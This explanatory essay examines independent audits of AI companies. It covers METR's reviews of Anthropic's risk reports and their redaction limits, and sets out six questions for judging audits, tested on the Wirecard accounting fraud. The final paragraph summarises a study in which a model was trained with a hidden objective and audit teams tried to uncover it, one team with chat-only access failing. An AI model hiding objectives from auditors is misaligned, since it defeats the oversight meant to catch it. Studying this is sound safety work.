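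Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report, so they depended on what Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The review also covered only one section. In a different section, on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months it hadn't run its bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web considered this the most serious matter in the report, and anyone who assumed METR's agreement covered the whole document would have missed it.

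In November METR published work based on much deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

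METR was free to share its main conclusions and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers could check less of the reviewers' reasoning than in October, even though the reviewers had seen more. Сизов reported that when Anthropic announced the new access, it said it would redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. A reporter could ask which terms applied and why they differed.

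METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It then published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. This counts against the idea that social ties keep METR quiet, but it doesn't answer SE Gyges's point about authority, because METR can't make Anthropic act on its criticism.

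### Six questions, tested on Wirecard

A reporter can ask six questions about any audit without judging its technical content: who paid for it, who chose the auditor, what the auditor saw, what the company refused to show, who decides what to publish, and what result would have counted as failure.

Wirecard, a German payments company, is a good test of these questions because its audits failed so badly. The accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020, EY refused to approve its 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion supposedly held in the Philippines existed. Within days, Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency.

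The *Financial Times* had been publishing evidence of irregularities at Wirecard for years. It later reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY, Wirecard's auditor, hadn't asked a bank in Singapore to confirm directly that it held up to €1 billion of the company's money. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

| Question | EY's audits of Wirecard | METR's October review |
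|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Wirecard | METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations |
| Who chose the auditor? | Shareholders, on the supervisory board's recommendation | Anthropic agreed to the review |
| What did the auditor see? | For some of the cash, documents from Wirecard and a trustee | Anthropic's internal report |
| What did the company withhold? | The public couldn't tell | The wider access it gave METR later |
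| Who decided what to publish? | EY published an opinion but not the evidence behind it | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| What would have counted as failure? | Missing proof of large bank balances | A higher risk, though the methods might not have detected it |

Asking who paid and chose the auditor wouldn't have helped much with Wirecard, because the answers would have been the same for honest listed companies, which also pay their auditors and have shareholders approve them. A question helps separate good audits from bad ones only if the answer tends to differ between them. The most revealing question was what the auditor saw, but the answer wasn't in EY's published opinions.

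In October 2019 Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate a newspaper's allegations of accounting fraud. In April 2020 Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. Days later KPMG reported that it couldn't verify much of the revenue Wirecard claimed from business partners, partly because it hadn't received the necessary records. Asking what KPMG had been unable to check would have revealed far more than asking whether it had found fraud.

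Counting the experts on each side would have been misleading in the case of Wirecard. In 2019 its critics were a newspaper and some investors who would profit if its share price fell. Wirecard had the support of a leading accounting firm and belonged to the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against its shares and filed a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. But much of the confidence in Wirecard depended on the audited accounts, so these endorsements were far from independent.

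### Whether auditing only moves trust elsewhere

An audit replaces trust in an AI company with trust in its auditor. A regulator can supervise the auditor, but then people have to trust the regulator, which can also be wrong. Germany's financial regulator defended the payments company Wirecard before its accounts turned out to be false. Germany's constitutional court ruled that official certification of voting machines was not enough, partly because citizens would have had to take the experts' word for it.

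Delegation can still help if people place their trust in those they have better evidence about. A citizen can't tell whether Anthropic's monitoring works, but can find out whether METR has published unwelcome findings or been blocked from doing so. Auditors, regulators, journalists and competitors can also catch one another's mistakes, provided they don't all depend on the same documents, so there doesn't have to be an endless chain of supervisors.

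Supervisors can also measure how well auditors do their job. In 2023 inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, found that auditors had approved accounts without enough evidence in about 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors chose many of those audits because they looked risky, so the rate for all audits was probably lower. Such inspections give investors information about auditors that they couldn't get from the audits themselves.

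AI auditors could build a track record by looking for problems that someone has planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and not examine its internals or training data, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and an objective that arises by accident may be harder to find than one planted on purpose. With many more trials, anyone could compare auditors by how many planted problems each found, how much access it had, and how many false alarms it raised.
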